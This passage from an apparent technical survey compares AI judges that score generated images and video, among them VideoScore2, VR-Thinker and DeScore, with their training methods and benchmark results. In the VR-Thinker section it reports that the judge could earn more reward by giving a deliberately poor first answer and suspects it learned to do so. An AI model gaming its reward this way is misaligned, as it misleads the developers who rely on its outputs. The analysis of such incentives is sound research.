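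UnifiedReward-Flex always judges images on three broad criteria: whether the image matches the prompt, visual quality, and aesthetics. It writes its own narrower criteria under each one and can add more broad ones. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin (a mythical hoofed animal), it added "Narrative & Interaction" and compared how well the two images conveyed the healing. It names a winner for each broad criterion and then an overall winner.

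Training again started with distillation, this time on a much larger scale. GPT-5.2 wrote structured evaluations of 45,000 pairs of images and 45,000 pairs of videos, and a newer version of UnifiedReward-Think, built on Qwen3-VL, learned to reproduce them. DPO came next. For each new pair, the judge wrote two evaluations:

- If only one reached the choice that people had made, it became the preferred evaluation.
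- If both did, GPT-5.2 picked the one with the better reasoning, and people checked its picks.
- If neither did, the trainers threw both away.

Unlike UnifiedReward-Think, Flex gets a training signal about its reasoning even when its verdict is right. The signal favours reasoning that, in GPT-5.2's judgement, adapts its criteria and refers to what the images show.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, images | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench, videos | MJ-Bench-Video |
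|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Flex after distillation only | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Flex with DPO, but no pairs in which both verdicts were right | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Flex, complete | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

With distillation alone, the judge scored below UnifiedReward-Think on three of the four tests, even with 90,000 evaluations from a far stronger teacher than GPT-4o. The last step added pairs in which both verdicts were right and only the reasoning differed, and it raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. It seems that training a judge to reason better can improve its choices, but the gain could also have come from the extra training data, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the same number of pairs of another kind.

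Flex's lead over UnifiedReward-Think is less secure. On GenAI-Bench's videos, the Flex paper gives UnifiedReward-Think 80.3%, which puts Flex 2.2 points ahead. UnifiedReward-Think's own earlier paper reported 82.3%, which would reduce the lead to 0.2 points.

Wang and colleagues also used the judges as the reward for training FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, with GRPO. The generator makes nine images for each prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and an image's reward depends on the share of the other eight that it beats, both overall and on the three standing criteria. On UniGenBench, a test of how closely images follow the prompt, FLUX.1-dev went from 59.4 to 60.9 with UnifiedReward as the reward, 68.9 with UnifiedReward-Think and 74.0 with Flex. UniGenBench has the same lead author, and the training prompts came from it. On GenEval, an outside test, the score rose from 62.2 to 66.3,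 68.2 and 69.6 with the same three judges, so their order is the same but the differences between them are smaller.

Reasoning makes training somewhat slower. One training step for FLUX.1-dev took 102 seconds with PickScore, 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 143 with Flex. Generating images takes up much of each step, whichever judge is used.

Yibin Wang has since applied the approach to interactive video. In *WorldReward* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a judge for generated scenes through which a user steers a camera. To compare two long videos, the judge splits them into segments of four camera commands, writes a comparison of each segment, and takes a vote across the segments. A version trained only on the preferences agreed less with people than versions that also learned to write the analysis.

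### MSRL: learning to judge from text first

UnifiedReward-Think and Flex both need preference labels on images and videos, which are expensive to collect, while preference data on plain text is abundant. In *MSRL* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues asked whether a judge could do most of its learning on text and then transfer the skill to images.

The judge is built on the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B. It first learns to write reasoning by imitating 40,000 text examples, then trains with GRPO on 400,000 pairs of text answers, with the parts of the network that process images frozen.

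In the middle stage, GPT-5 captions the images and videos in 20,000 multimodal samples, and the judge trains on the captions instead. Its reward increases by 0.2 if it correctly names the type of task, such as image understanding, before it starts to reason. This stage also includes some of the earlier text pairs so that the judge doesn't forget what it learned from them.

Next, the judge learns to work without GPT-5's captions. For each sample, the caption-trained judge writes several evaluations. The trainers take a majority vote on the verdict, discard evaluations that disagree with it or have the wrong format, and keep the most confident of the rest. The judge then learns to produce both the caption and that evaluation from the image alone, so it describes the image in writing before judging it.

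The last stage is GRPO on 20,000 samples with the actual images and videos. Removing one piece of the training at a time gave these results:

| Judge, all from InternVL3.5-8B | VL-RewardBench, mean of the three categories (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the multimodal labels only, no written reasoning | 66.6 |
| MSRL without the text stage | 68.8 |
| MSRL without GRPO on captions | 74.3 |
| MSRL without learning to caption and judge from the image alone | 73.4 |
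| MSRL without GRPO on images and videos | 72.6 |
| MSRL, complete | 75.9 |

The text stage matters most by far. A judge given no GRPO training on images still beat the ordinary judge by 6 points, so much of what a judge needs seems to have little to do with vision. It has to detect unhelpful or self-contradictory answers, and it can learn to do that from text.

MSRL's gains are also spread differently across categories from those reported for UnifiedReward-Think. Compared with the ordinary judge, MSRL improved from 57.2% to 75.4% on general questions and from 68.2% to 74.2% on reasoning problems, but only from 74.5% to 78.2% on hallucination. Hallucination pairs depend most on visual perception, which text-only practice can't improve.

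MSRL scores higher than UnifiedReward-Think on answers about images (75.9% against 72.2%, each the mean of the three categories) and on GenAI-Bench's images (75.7% against 72.5%). It scores slightly lower on GenAI-Bench's videos (81.4% against 82.3%) and on VideoGen-RewardBench (80.1% against 80.5%). But MSRL started from a stronger model. Before any training as a judge, its base model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 52.7% on VL-RewardBench, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which UnifiedReward-Think descends from, scored 36.5%.

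Taking the majority decision from 16 of the judge's evaluations raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 75.9% to 77.5%. Generating 16 times as much text for a 1.6-point gain isn't worthwhile in training, but it may be for a one-off comparison between two systems.

It is unclear from these experiments how much writing out the reasoning helps. The version without the text stage wrote its reasoning and beat the judge that writes nothing by only 2.2 points. The other 7.1 points came with the text stage, in which the judge both saw 400,000 more preferences and practised reasoning about them. Wang and colleagues did not train a judge on those 400,000 pairs with bare verdicts. They also did not ask the finished judge to answer without writing, a test that Yibin Wang's team had run on UnifiedReward-Think.

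## VideoScore2 and VR-Thinker: reasoning about video

UnifiedReward-Think judges video much as it judges images. It receives some frames at the start, then reasons only in text. VideoScore2, released in September 2025, also reasons only in text but specialises in generated video. VR-Thinker, released a month later, can request more frames while it reasons.

### Why video is harder to judge

Video frames quickly fill up a judge's input. In VR-Thinker, one frame takes about 500 tokens, while a step of written reasoning usually takes fewer than 400. VR-Thinker therefore starts with eight frames, four from each of the two videos it compares.

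A judge that sees only four frames of a video can miss brief errors. About a sixth of the clips in VideoGen-RewardBench have roughly 173 frames, so four evenly spaced samples fall about 43 frames apart. If a ball in one of these clips sinks through the floor for ten frames and then reappears, the judge has about a 23% chance of getting a frame that shows it.

A judge can see enough frames and still miss the motion. In IsoVRBench, the scorer VideoReward takes ten frames from a 5.1-second clip, and UnifiedReward 2.0 takes eight. VideoReward preferred the original clip to a shuffled copy 60.8% of the time, and to a copy with held frames 71.6% of the time. For UnifiedReward 2.0, the figures were 52.6% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing. Across all the models tested, however, Li and colleagues found that the number of frames did not predict accuracy on either task.

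### VideoScore2: analyses built from human comments

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group's earlier scalar scorer, VideoScore, with a judge that writes an analysis before scoring a clip. It rates visual quality, how well the clip matches its prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency, each from 1 to 5.

Fifteen annotators scored 27,168 clips from more than 20 generators and wrote short comments, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". Each annotator saw ten clips made from the same prompt in a row, which made it easier to use the scale consistently.

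Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the annotators' comments into full analyses, mostly 200 to 600 words long. It was given the comments and some frames but not the human scores, and had to give its own. It was told to use the comments without mentioning them. He and colleagues kept the human score if Claude's was within one point of it, and averaged the two if they were two points apart. If any score was three or more points off, Claude scored the whole clip again, up to three times.

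In a sample of 14,853 scores, Claude matched the annotator exactly 32% of the time, even with the comments to guide it. It was one point off in 52% of cases, two in 14% and three or more in 3%. GPT-5-mini then edited the analyses to fit the final scores, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". The analyses do at least draw on a person's comments, unlike GPT-4o's reasons for LLaVA-Critic's pairs. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), cautions that VideoScore2 inherits the biases of these partly model-generated annotations.

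Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learns to reproduce the analyses and scores through supervised fine-tuning, then trains with GRPO on the scores alone. The reward is 1.0 if all three scores match the labels, 0.7 if one is off by a point, 0.4 if two are, and 0.1 if all three are. If any score is off by two or more points, the reward is zero.

Suppose the labels are 4, 2 and 3. The answer 4, 3, 3 earns 0.7, and 4, 4, 3 earns nothing, although two of its scores are right. Guessing all three scores correctly is much less likely than guessing the better of two videos, because there are 125 possible combinations. But the answer 3, 3, 3 still earns 0.4, so the reward favours middle scores when the judge is unsure.

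He and colleagues stopped GRPO after 300 steps, partly because of results on their test sets, so those results may be slightly optimistic. Accuracy on their own test set ranged from 42.0% to 45.1% across the checkpoints they tried. In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of fluctuation to training reasoning and score as one chain with GRPO.

### Reading out the number

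VideoScore2 ends its answer with three single-digit scores. Because whole-number scores often tie, it multiplies each one by the probability the model gave it, normalized over the five possible scores. For example, a 4 with probability 0.9 becomes 3.6.

This formula can reverse the judge's ranking of two clips. A 4 with probability 0.6 becomes 2.4, while a 3 with probability 0.95 becomes 2.85. Averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, would avoid this. If the remaining 0.4 is on the digit 3, the 4 becomes 3.6. Li and colleagues used such an average for the judges in IsoVRBench because whole digits left one of them, Qwen3-VL, tied on about half of the pairs.

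Even so, the fractional scores are useful. When VideoScore2 gave whole-number scores instead, its accuracy on pairs from T2VQA-DB, a set of videos with human quality ratings, fell from 50.6% to 30.2%. On the other benchmarks, its accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points.

### What the written analysis changed

On 500 clips held out from its own dataset, VideoScore2 gave exactly the human score 44.4% of the time and came within a point 90.8% of the time. The next best model, the older VideoScore, did so 38.4% and 86.8% of the time. GPT-5, with no special training for the task, matched the human score exactly only 26.2% of the time. VideoScore2's advantage over VideoScore came from scoring visual quality and the match to the prompt, while on physical consistency it was barely better (39.1% against 38.9%).

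He and colleagues also trained a version that wrote no analysis, but they trained it only through the first stage. The first two outside benchmarks in the table consist of pairs, with ties counted. The other columns give the share of exact scores.

| Version | Own test set | VideoGen-RewardBench (pairs) | T2VQA-DB (pairs) | MJ-Bench-Video (scores) | VideoPhy2 (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, no analysis | 32.2 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 21.8 |
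| Fine-tuning only, with analysis | 39.8 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 30.0 |
| GRPO only, with analysis | 36.7 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 27.7 |
| Both stages (finished VideoScore2) | 44.4 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 65.8 | 33.6 |
| Best other scorer on each test | 38.4 | 59.7 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 37.6 |

Having the judge write an analysis raised the share of exact scores by about eight percentage points but lowered preference accuracy by four points on one set of pairs and six on the other. GRPO did not reverse the drop in preference accuracy, so the final judge is worse at choosing between videos than the simpler version that wrote no analysis.

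One explanation is that the analyses teach the judge how annotators use the scale, which matters for choosing between a 3 and a 4 but much less for ranking two clips. VideoScore2 also scores each clip separately and samples its text with some randomness, so a minor remark in one analysis could reverse the order of two similar clips. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the idea that writing an analysis before scoring improves agreement with human preferences.

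As He and colleagues report, VideoScore2 has the best average over the four outside benchmarks (50.4% against 46.1% for the next best), but it leads on only one of them, T2VQA-DB, by 0.2 points.

They also say that people inspected the analyses, but they give three examples and no error counts. One is a video of a farmer planting corn that should ripen quickly. According to the analysis, the corn never ripens and the farmer never clearly wipes off sweat or smiles, so the video gets a 2 for its match to the prompt. A reader could check these claims against the video, but three examples are too few to show how often such claims are wrong.

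### An independent test on science videos

*Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, August 2026) tested VideoScore2 on videos that are supposed to show scientific processes. In one prompt, someone taps the tendon below a seated person's knee with a rubber hammer. The lower leg should then kick, but the prompt doesn't mention this, so a judge needs prior knowledge of the reflex to score the video correctly.

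Experts wrote a reference guide and a scoring rubric for each prompt, and other experts rated 1,500 videos from ten generators. Zhang and colleagues then measured the Pearson correlation between these ratings and those of other raters.

| Rater | Visual quality | Match to prompt | Scientific correctness | Consistency over time and space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with guide and rubric | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.796 |
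| Non-experts without them | 0.832 | 0.741 | 0.682 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3.5-397B with guide and rubric | 0.535 | 0.739 | 0.717 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with guide and rubric | 0.459 | 0.640 | 0.644 | 0.483 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.479 | 0.604 | 0.498 | 0.482 |
| VideoScore | 0.448 | 0.581 | 0.406 | 0.463 |
| VideoReward | 0.507 | 0.556 | 0.389 | 0.445 |

VideoScore2 did better than VideoScore in every column, most clearly on scientific correctness. Among the judges, Qwen3.5-9B is the fairest comparison because it is close to VideoScore2 in size. The two score nearly the same on visual quality and consistency, but Qwen3.5-9B does much better on scientific correctness, even though it writes only two or three sentences before giving a score.

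That gap probably comes from the guide and rubric, which tell the judge what the video should show. They also raised the non-experts' correlation on scientific correctness from 0.682 to 0.825. Zhang and colleagues averaged VideoScore2's three scores into one and compared that average with all four expert ratings, which puts VideoScore2 at a disadvantage. The test provides little evidence about whether VideoScore2's long analyses help, but it suggests that a judge gains more from knowing what to look for than from writing at length.

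### VR-Thinker: asking for more frames

*VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem of missing frames. Its judge starts with eight frames and can call a tool that returns any others by number.

One published example is a judgment of two videos for the prompt "a girl is walking forward, camera moves down". Video 1 shows a girl walking in a park-like place, and video 2 shows an empty street.

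In the first round, the judge summarises the eight frames and notes that video 1 fits the prompt. It finds no girl in video 2, but adds that she may appear in frames it hasn't seen. Its provisional answer favours video 1 on prompt match, visual quality and overall, with a tie on motion. It gives this answer the lowest of three confidence levels and requests frames 24, 28, 32, 36, 84, 88, 92 and 96.

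In the second round, the judge summarises the new frames, noting that the street is still empty and the girl's legs move naturally. It now prefers video 1 on motion as well, and chooses it as the final verdict.

The second look changed one of the four choices but not the overall winner. Wang and colleagues call such behaviour "overly cautious", because the empty street was already obvious. The judge's frame numbers imply that the original frames were 12 apart, so it had already seen four of the eight frames it requested. Even after the second look, it had not seen most of video 2.

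Fetched frames stay in the input for only one more round, after which the judge relies on its written summary. This keeps the visual input at about (8 + 8) × 500 = 8,000 tokens, however many rounds there are. Keeping every frame from five such requests would take 24,000 tokens. But if the judge misreads a fetched frame, the mistake can stay in the summary after the frame is gone.

### Training the judge to look again

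VR-Thinker also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and is trained in three stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes reasoning that includes requests for frames for about 1,200 pairs of videos, and VR-Thinker learns to imitate this reasoning. Wang and colleagues keep only examples in which the overall verdict and all three verdicts on match to the prompt, visual quality and motion agree with the human labels. Replacing GPT-4o with either of two open models made almost no difference to the finished judge.

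The second stage applies rejection sampling to the judge's own answers, with the same filter. More data helped at first, but using 40,000 examples made the final judge worse.

The third stage is GRPO. To reward fewer lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues base half of the accuracy reward on the overall verdict and half on the three separate ones. They estimate that with a single verdict (video 1, video 2 or a tie) and 70% accuracy, 15% of answers are right by luck. Four verdicts have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, which cuts their estimate to 0.375%.

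That figure is too optimistic. It holds only if a guessing judge picks evenly among the 81 combinations, but a judge that prefers video 1 overall will usually prefer it on most of the separate questions too. The reward also gives partial credit, so a judge that guesses only the overall verdict correctly still gets some reward.

Another reward encourages the judge to improve its answer between rounds. It adds up the improvements and multiplies the total by 0.2. The intermediate steps cancel out:

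gain reward = 0.2 × (accuracy reward of last answer − accuracy reward of first answer)

Suppose the judge's first answer gets only one of the separate verdicts right, which is worth 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17, and its last answer gets everything right, which is worth 1. The gain reward is 0.2 × 0.83 ≈ 0.17, for a total of 1.17, while a judge that was right from the start gets 1.00. The judge can therefore score higher by giving a poor first answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened when they raised the multiplier above 0.2, since the judge could stay neutral early to collect a larger gain later. The same incentive exists at 0.2, but it is weaker.

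Training also gives a small reward to answers that fetch frames when few of the sampled answers do. Without it, the judge may rely on text alone, because that is often enough and a faulty frame request lowers its reward.

### A second look or more text?

Wang and colleagues compared VR-Thinker with judges that reason only in text, and also gave those judges more frames. These accuracies exclude ties.

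| Judge | GenAI-Bench, videos | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, 8 frames | 76.8 | 78.6 | 69.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 8 frames | 80.4 | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 32 frames | 81.0 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 256 frames | 79.8 | 78.7 | 73.1 |
| VR-Thinker | 82.3 | 80.5 | 75.6 |

VR-Thinker leads on all three benchmarks and took 7.6 seconds per judgment, compared with 10.3 for UnifiedReward-Think with 32 frames. But the lead is fragile, because the figures for UnifiedReward-Think from its own developers and from the MSRL comparison exactly match VR-Thinker's on the first two benchmarks. VR-Thinker also has a newer base model, and plain UnifiedReward did slightly better than VR-Thinker on GenAI-Bench's videos when built on that model.

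The results on long videos are more persuasive. On the longest 10% of videos in each benchmark, VR-Thinker's accuracy fell by less than a point, to 81.4%, 79.6% and 74.8%, while UnifiedReward-Think's fell by 4.0, 2.4 and 2.3 points. Because this compares each judge with itself, a stronger base model can't explain the result as easily. A second look should also help most on long videos, since a fixed number of frames covers a smaller share of each one.

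Wang and colleagues also tested the second look by returning random frames instead of the ones the judge requested, and they report a clear drop in accuracy. This shows that the choice of frames matters, but the judge was trained to receive the frames it requested, so some of the drop may come from random frames being unlike its training input. They did not compare against a judge retrained without the tool to reason from the same starting frames.

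*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) helps to explain what written reasoning can and can't do, though it studies a different task, checking statements about videos. In one test, a hidden object moves as cups are shuffled, and the frames show each move. The models saw two videos with the same first and last frames but different moves, and had to pick the right account of each. Guessing gets both right 25% of the time. When the models answered directly, they usually gave the same answer to both videos. Qwen3-VL-32B got both right only 9% of the time this way, but every time when it reasoned in writing first. Written reasoning also improved two other models, from 9% to 90% and from 5% to 70%, while a fourth, smaller model only reached the level of guessing.

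Written reasoning helped those models work out where the object was after each move. It did not help significantly on 400 natural videos, where the models first had to find the relevant event. When one of the two statements was a false claim that an event had not happened, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 23.5 points and InternVL3.5-38B's by 22.9. These models could not retrieve more frames.

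Writing more text can help a judge combine what it has already seen, but it can't reveal an event that the sampled frames missed. A second look at the video can reveal such events, and it probably helps more than further text when videos are long. On clips of ordinary length, VR-Thinker's results don't show a clear advantage over a good judge that looks once.

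## DeScore: written reasoning with a separate scoring head

DeScore, released in May 2026, writes an analysis, and a separate part of the network turns it into a score. VideoScore2 and VR-Thinker instead write their verdict as the last few tokens of an answer, and GRPO trains the whole answer on a single total reward. Yuan Wang and colleagues built DeScore at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video generator, with two academic partners.

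### One reward for a whole answer

GRPO has a credit-assignment problem because, as *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) explains, it gives every token in an answer the same reward signal, whatever the token contributed. Suppose a clip should show a red car driving left, but it shows a blue car driving right. If a judge describes the clip correctly but wrongly gives it 4 out of 5 for matching the prompt, the reward is low, and GRPO makes the whole answer less probable, including the correct description. If another answer calls the car red but still ends with the right score, 2, GRPO reinforces the misreading.

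Over many answers the errors partly cancel, because accurate descriptions lead to the right score more often than inaccurate ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with very large groups of answers, GRPO pushes each token in the same average direction as a method that credits tokens individually. The difficulty is therefore noise in small groups, and DeScore's groups contain only eight answers.

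Wang and colleagues argue that the noise grows with the length of the answer. Leaving out some details, the update from one answer is

update = A × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where A is the answer's advantage, T is the number of tokens, and g_t is the change that would make token t more probable. Given the tokens before it, each g_t averages zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If all the terms are about equally noisy, an answer of 400 tokens has 400 times the variance of a one-token answer, and its typical noise is 20 times as large.

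Their proof treats A as independent of the g terms. If that were true, the average update would be zero and the judge would learn nothing, so the proof describes only the noise. The formula also omits GRPO's division by the length of the answer, but that division shrinks the signal and the noise alike. Still, a score at the end of a long text seems hard to train this way.

The DeScore paper also objects that a score written as text has no numerical scale during training. In supervised fine-tuning, writing 4 when the label is 5 is penalized about as much as writing 1, and GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong digit without indicating whether the score should be higher or lower. The objection is weaker for VideoScore2, whose reward gives partial credit for near misses. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the preferred video's score up and the other's down, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(d), where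 d is the preferred video's score minus the other's. The gradient is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred video leads by 3.

### The scoring head

DeScore starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. Its instructions tell it to work out from the prompt what the video should show, describe what the video shows, and then compare the two on subject, dynamics, camera, environment and style. It rates each one 0, 1 or 2, or marks it as not applicable.

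A special token follows the analysis. The network processes this token with the video, the prompt and the analysis in its input, and a small regression head converts the token's hidden state (the numbers the network computes for it) into a score. VideoReward, the Kling team's earlier scalar scorer, also computes scores from special tokens, but without writing an analysis first.

Other reward models had already combined a critique with a scoring head. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) did this for text and beat ordinary scalar scorers by 4.65 and 5.84 points at two model sizes. The gain depended on training the head on the model's own critiques. A head trained on a stronger model's critiques did significantly worse, probably because it later received weaker ones.

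*MM-RLHF* (2025) applied the design to answers about images and video. On a test of 170 pairs, accuracy was 75% without critiques and 85% with the model's own critiques. It reached 93% when the head read human comments instead. The head's accuracy evidently depends a lot on the quality of the critiques.

### Training the score

Wang and colleagues captioned real videos and gave the captions to several generators as prompts. Annotators compared the resulting clips on how well they matched the prompt in five respects: objects, dynamics, environment, style and camera movement. This produced 22,000 training pairs and 1,469 test pairs.

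For the first stage, the original Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an analysis of each clip. The researchers kept a pair only if the analyses implied the same preference as the human label. They then jointly trained the network and the scoring head with the Bradley-Terry loss. They randomly hid the analysis, so the head sometimes had to score the clip from the video and prompt alone.

The filter makes this masking more important because every analysis that passes it points to the right answer, so a head can do very well in training by reading only the text. In use, some analyses will be wrong, and such a head would repeat their errors. Wang and colleagues also found that the score token paid more attention to the video after masking, although attention is only a rough sign of what determines a score.

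### Training the text

The second stage uses two losses at once:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.005 × Bradley-Terry loss

The small coefficient is meant to balance the sizes of the two gradients. DeScore writes eight analyses of each clip, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores that follow the preferred clip's analyses with those that follow the other clip's. The head is therefore trained on analyses from the current version of DeScore, as Ankner and colleagues recommend.

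GRPO trains the analyses on a weighted sum of three rewards:

- **Format:** 1 if the analysis has the required structure and includes the five sub-scores, otherwise 0.
- **Quality:** the share of sub-scores that match the reference labels.
- **Length:** 0 below 500 tokens, 0.2 from 500, 0.4 from 1,000, 0.6 from 1,500, and 1 from 2,000.

The reference sub-scores appear to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote analyses for this stage, which the trainers again filtered by the human preference. If so, the quality reward mostly measures agreement with Gemini, and nothing checks the written reasoning that leads to the sub-scores.

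The length reward never penalises long analyses, since 5,000 tokens earn as much as 2,000, although Wang and colleagues say it discourages both very short and very long ones. If the three rewards had equal weight, an analysis of 1,400 tokens with all five sub-scores right would earn 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, while one of 2,000 tokens with only three right would earn 1 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.6. The judge would learn to write about 1,500 words per clip, several times the length of VideoScore2's analyses, whether or not there was that much to say. The length reward stops having an effect once all eight analyses in a group pass 2,000 tokens, because GRPO rewards only differences within a group. By Wang and colleagues' argument, longer analyses also make GRPO noisier, and they did not test DeScore without the length reward.

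DeScore's design keeps the credit-assignment problem from affecting the final score, but the problem remains within the analysis, where the sentences and the five sub-scores still share one reward. *AnchorCredit* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters, though it studied a different task, predicting product attributes such as weight and dimensions. Giving separate credit only to the output values left the error in predicted weights at about 31%, the same as ordinary GRPO, while giving it only to the reasoning sentences cut the error to 25%.

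The reward for DeScore's text also doesn't depend on the final score, so an analysis that leads the head to the wrong preference still gets the full reward if its format, sub-scores and length are right. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes a method that also trains the judgment and the reasoning separately, but rewards reasoning by how much it helps the judge reach the correct preference.

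### What each part added

Wang and colleagues trained several reduced versions from the same base model. Only the in-domain figures count ties. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the human labels cover only how well each video matches the prompt.

| Version | In-domain pairs | GenAI-Bench, videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer, no analysis | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| First stage, no masking | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
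| First stage, with masking | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Fully generative judge, verdict as text | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Both stages, no Bradley-Terry loss in the second | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| Second stage only | 72.0 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Both stages (finished DeScore) | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the analysis helps, because these versions share the same training pairs, settings and loss. The base model itself wrote the analyses, without a stronger teacher. Adding them raised accuracy by 2.7 to 6.5 points, and masking added another 1.8 to 4.9. In VideoScore2, an analysis lowered preference accuracy, possibly because that model learned to reproduce scores, while DeScore's head learns directly from pairs.

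The scalar scorer is a weak baseline, though. It barely beats guessing on GenAI-Bench, where VideoReward gets 72.8% with a base model a quarter of the size but about eight times as many training pairs. Wang and colleagues found that their scalar version needed far more data to approach DeScore's accuracy. So reasoning may mainly make up for a shortage of labels, and its advantage could shrink as the training data grows.

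The effect of the Bradley-Terry loss in the second stage is also fairly clear, because the two versions that started from the first stage differ only in whether they kept that loss. It added 4.3 points on the in-domain pairs, 1.1 on GenAI-Bench and 12.0 on VideoGen-RewardBench. Without it, the score could drift as GRPO changed the network beneath the scoring head. The first stage matters less once both losses are in use, adding 1.4 points on the in-domain pairs, or about 21 of the 1,469.

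DeScore beat the fully generative judge by 5.1 to 6.8 points, but the lead can't be credited to the separate head alone because the two models differ in other ways. The generative judge compares two videos at once, while DeScore scores them separately. The generative judge also began by imitating Gemini's analyses and needed extra data in the GRPO stage before it trained reliably. The extra data should have helped it, which makes DeScore's lead more impressive, but the other differences could have favored either model.

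A score can also be trained directly without a separate head. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge score videos against a written rubric. When the judge wrote its scores as text, two-thirds of the video pairs tied. They instead used the probability-weighted average of the digits, and trained the gap between two videos' averages to match the gap in human scores.

### Stability

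Preference accuracy rose smoothly when Wang and colleagues trained the scalar scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss, and fluctuated a lot when they trained the generative judge with GRPO. This fits their argument about noise, but the two models also differ in architecture and data. Neither curve comes from DeScore, which still uses GRPO in its second stage, though only for 65 steps.

### Against released models

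| Model | In-domain pairs | GenAI-Bench, videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 64.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 57.8 | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| VideoScore2 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 49.7 |
| DeScore | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

DeScore's lead is largest on the in-domain pairs, which resemble its training data. Some of the baseline figures are questionable. UnifiedReward-Think gets 70.9% on GenAI-Bench in DeScore's comparison, but it got more than 80% in its developers' tests and in the VR-Thinker comparison, which would put it ahead of DeScore. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues compared UnifiedReward-Think's overall choice with labels that cover only how well the video matches the prompt, which puts it at a disadvantage. They did not include VR-Thinker in the comparison. DeScore's lead of about four points over VideoReward on the two outside benchmarks is more credible,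 because VideoReward's figures match those its developers published.

VideoGen-RewardBench may not be an entirely "outside" test either. Li and colleagues found that VideoReward was trained on clips from the benchmark's generators and had learned a ranking of them. People preferred clips from the generator CogVideo in 44.8% of its comparisons on VideoGen-RewardBench but 28.1% on a newer test, where VideoReward still scored them higher in 40.9%. All the generators that produced DeScore's training clips are also in VideoReward's training set, so DeScore could have learned a similar ranking.

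Wang and colleagues also show a case in which DeScore's analysis is flawed but its score is right. This tolerance is useful when the judge misreads a video, but it also means that a developer can't assume the analysis explains the score. Because masking taught the head to work without an analysis, it would be easy to run the finished DeScore without one and measure how much the text affects its scores. They did not report this test. *Z-Reward* (2026) trains a smaller model to reproduce a reasoning judge's distribution of scores directly, without writing an analysis.

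### Training a video generator

Wang and colleagues then used DeScore to train Wan-2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, on 10,000 prompts. One version used a form of GRPO with DeScore's scores as the reward, and the other used DPO on pairs of clips that DeScore had ranked. Both versions improved on all five reported aspects of VBench, an automated test of generated video. With GRPO, aesthetic quality rose from 0.547 to 0.645 and image quality from 0.669 to 0.706.

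DeScore judges how well a video matches its prompt, but none of the five aspects measures that. Wang and colleagues show a few clips that follow their prompts better after training, but they report no human ratings and did not train the generator with a different reward model for comparison. Better-looking videos don't necessarily match their prompts better. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator with one variant of DPO, VideoReward scored its videos higher than the original generator's 88% of the time on visual quality but only 28% of the time on the match to the prompt.

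## RationalRewards: critiques built from known human preferences

DeScore's first training stage had the model write analyses without knowing the human choice, then kept only those that agreed with it. RationalRewards, which appeared in April 2026, instead shows a model which image people preferred before it writes an explanation.

This gets around a shortage of written reasons, since people have recorded hundreds of thousands of choices between generated images but rarely explained them. VideoScore2's analyses started from short human comments, but *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a model supply all the reasons. Haozhe Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology led the team. A different group, Yibin Wang's, built UnifiedReward.

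RationalRewards judges generated and edited images. In editing, the input is a source image with an instruction such as "make the car red", and a good result follows the instruction and leaves everything else unchanged.

### From a choice to a critique

Wang and colleagues started with 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of generated images, all with human preferences. The teacher is Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. Its input includes the prompt, both images and a line stating which one people preferred. The teacher scores each image from 1 to 4 on how well it follows the prompt, its physical and visual quality, and how well it renders any words. For edits, the teacher also scores how well the image preserves the source. It justifies its scores, names a winner for each aspect and ends with a summary.

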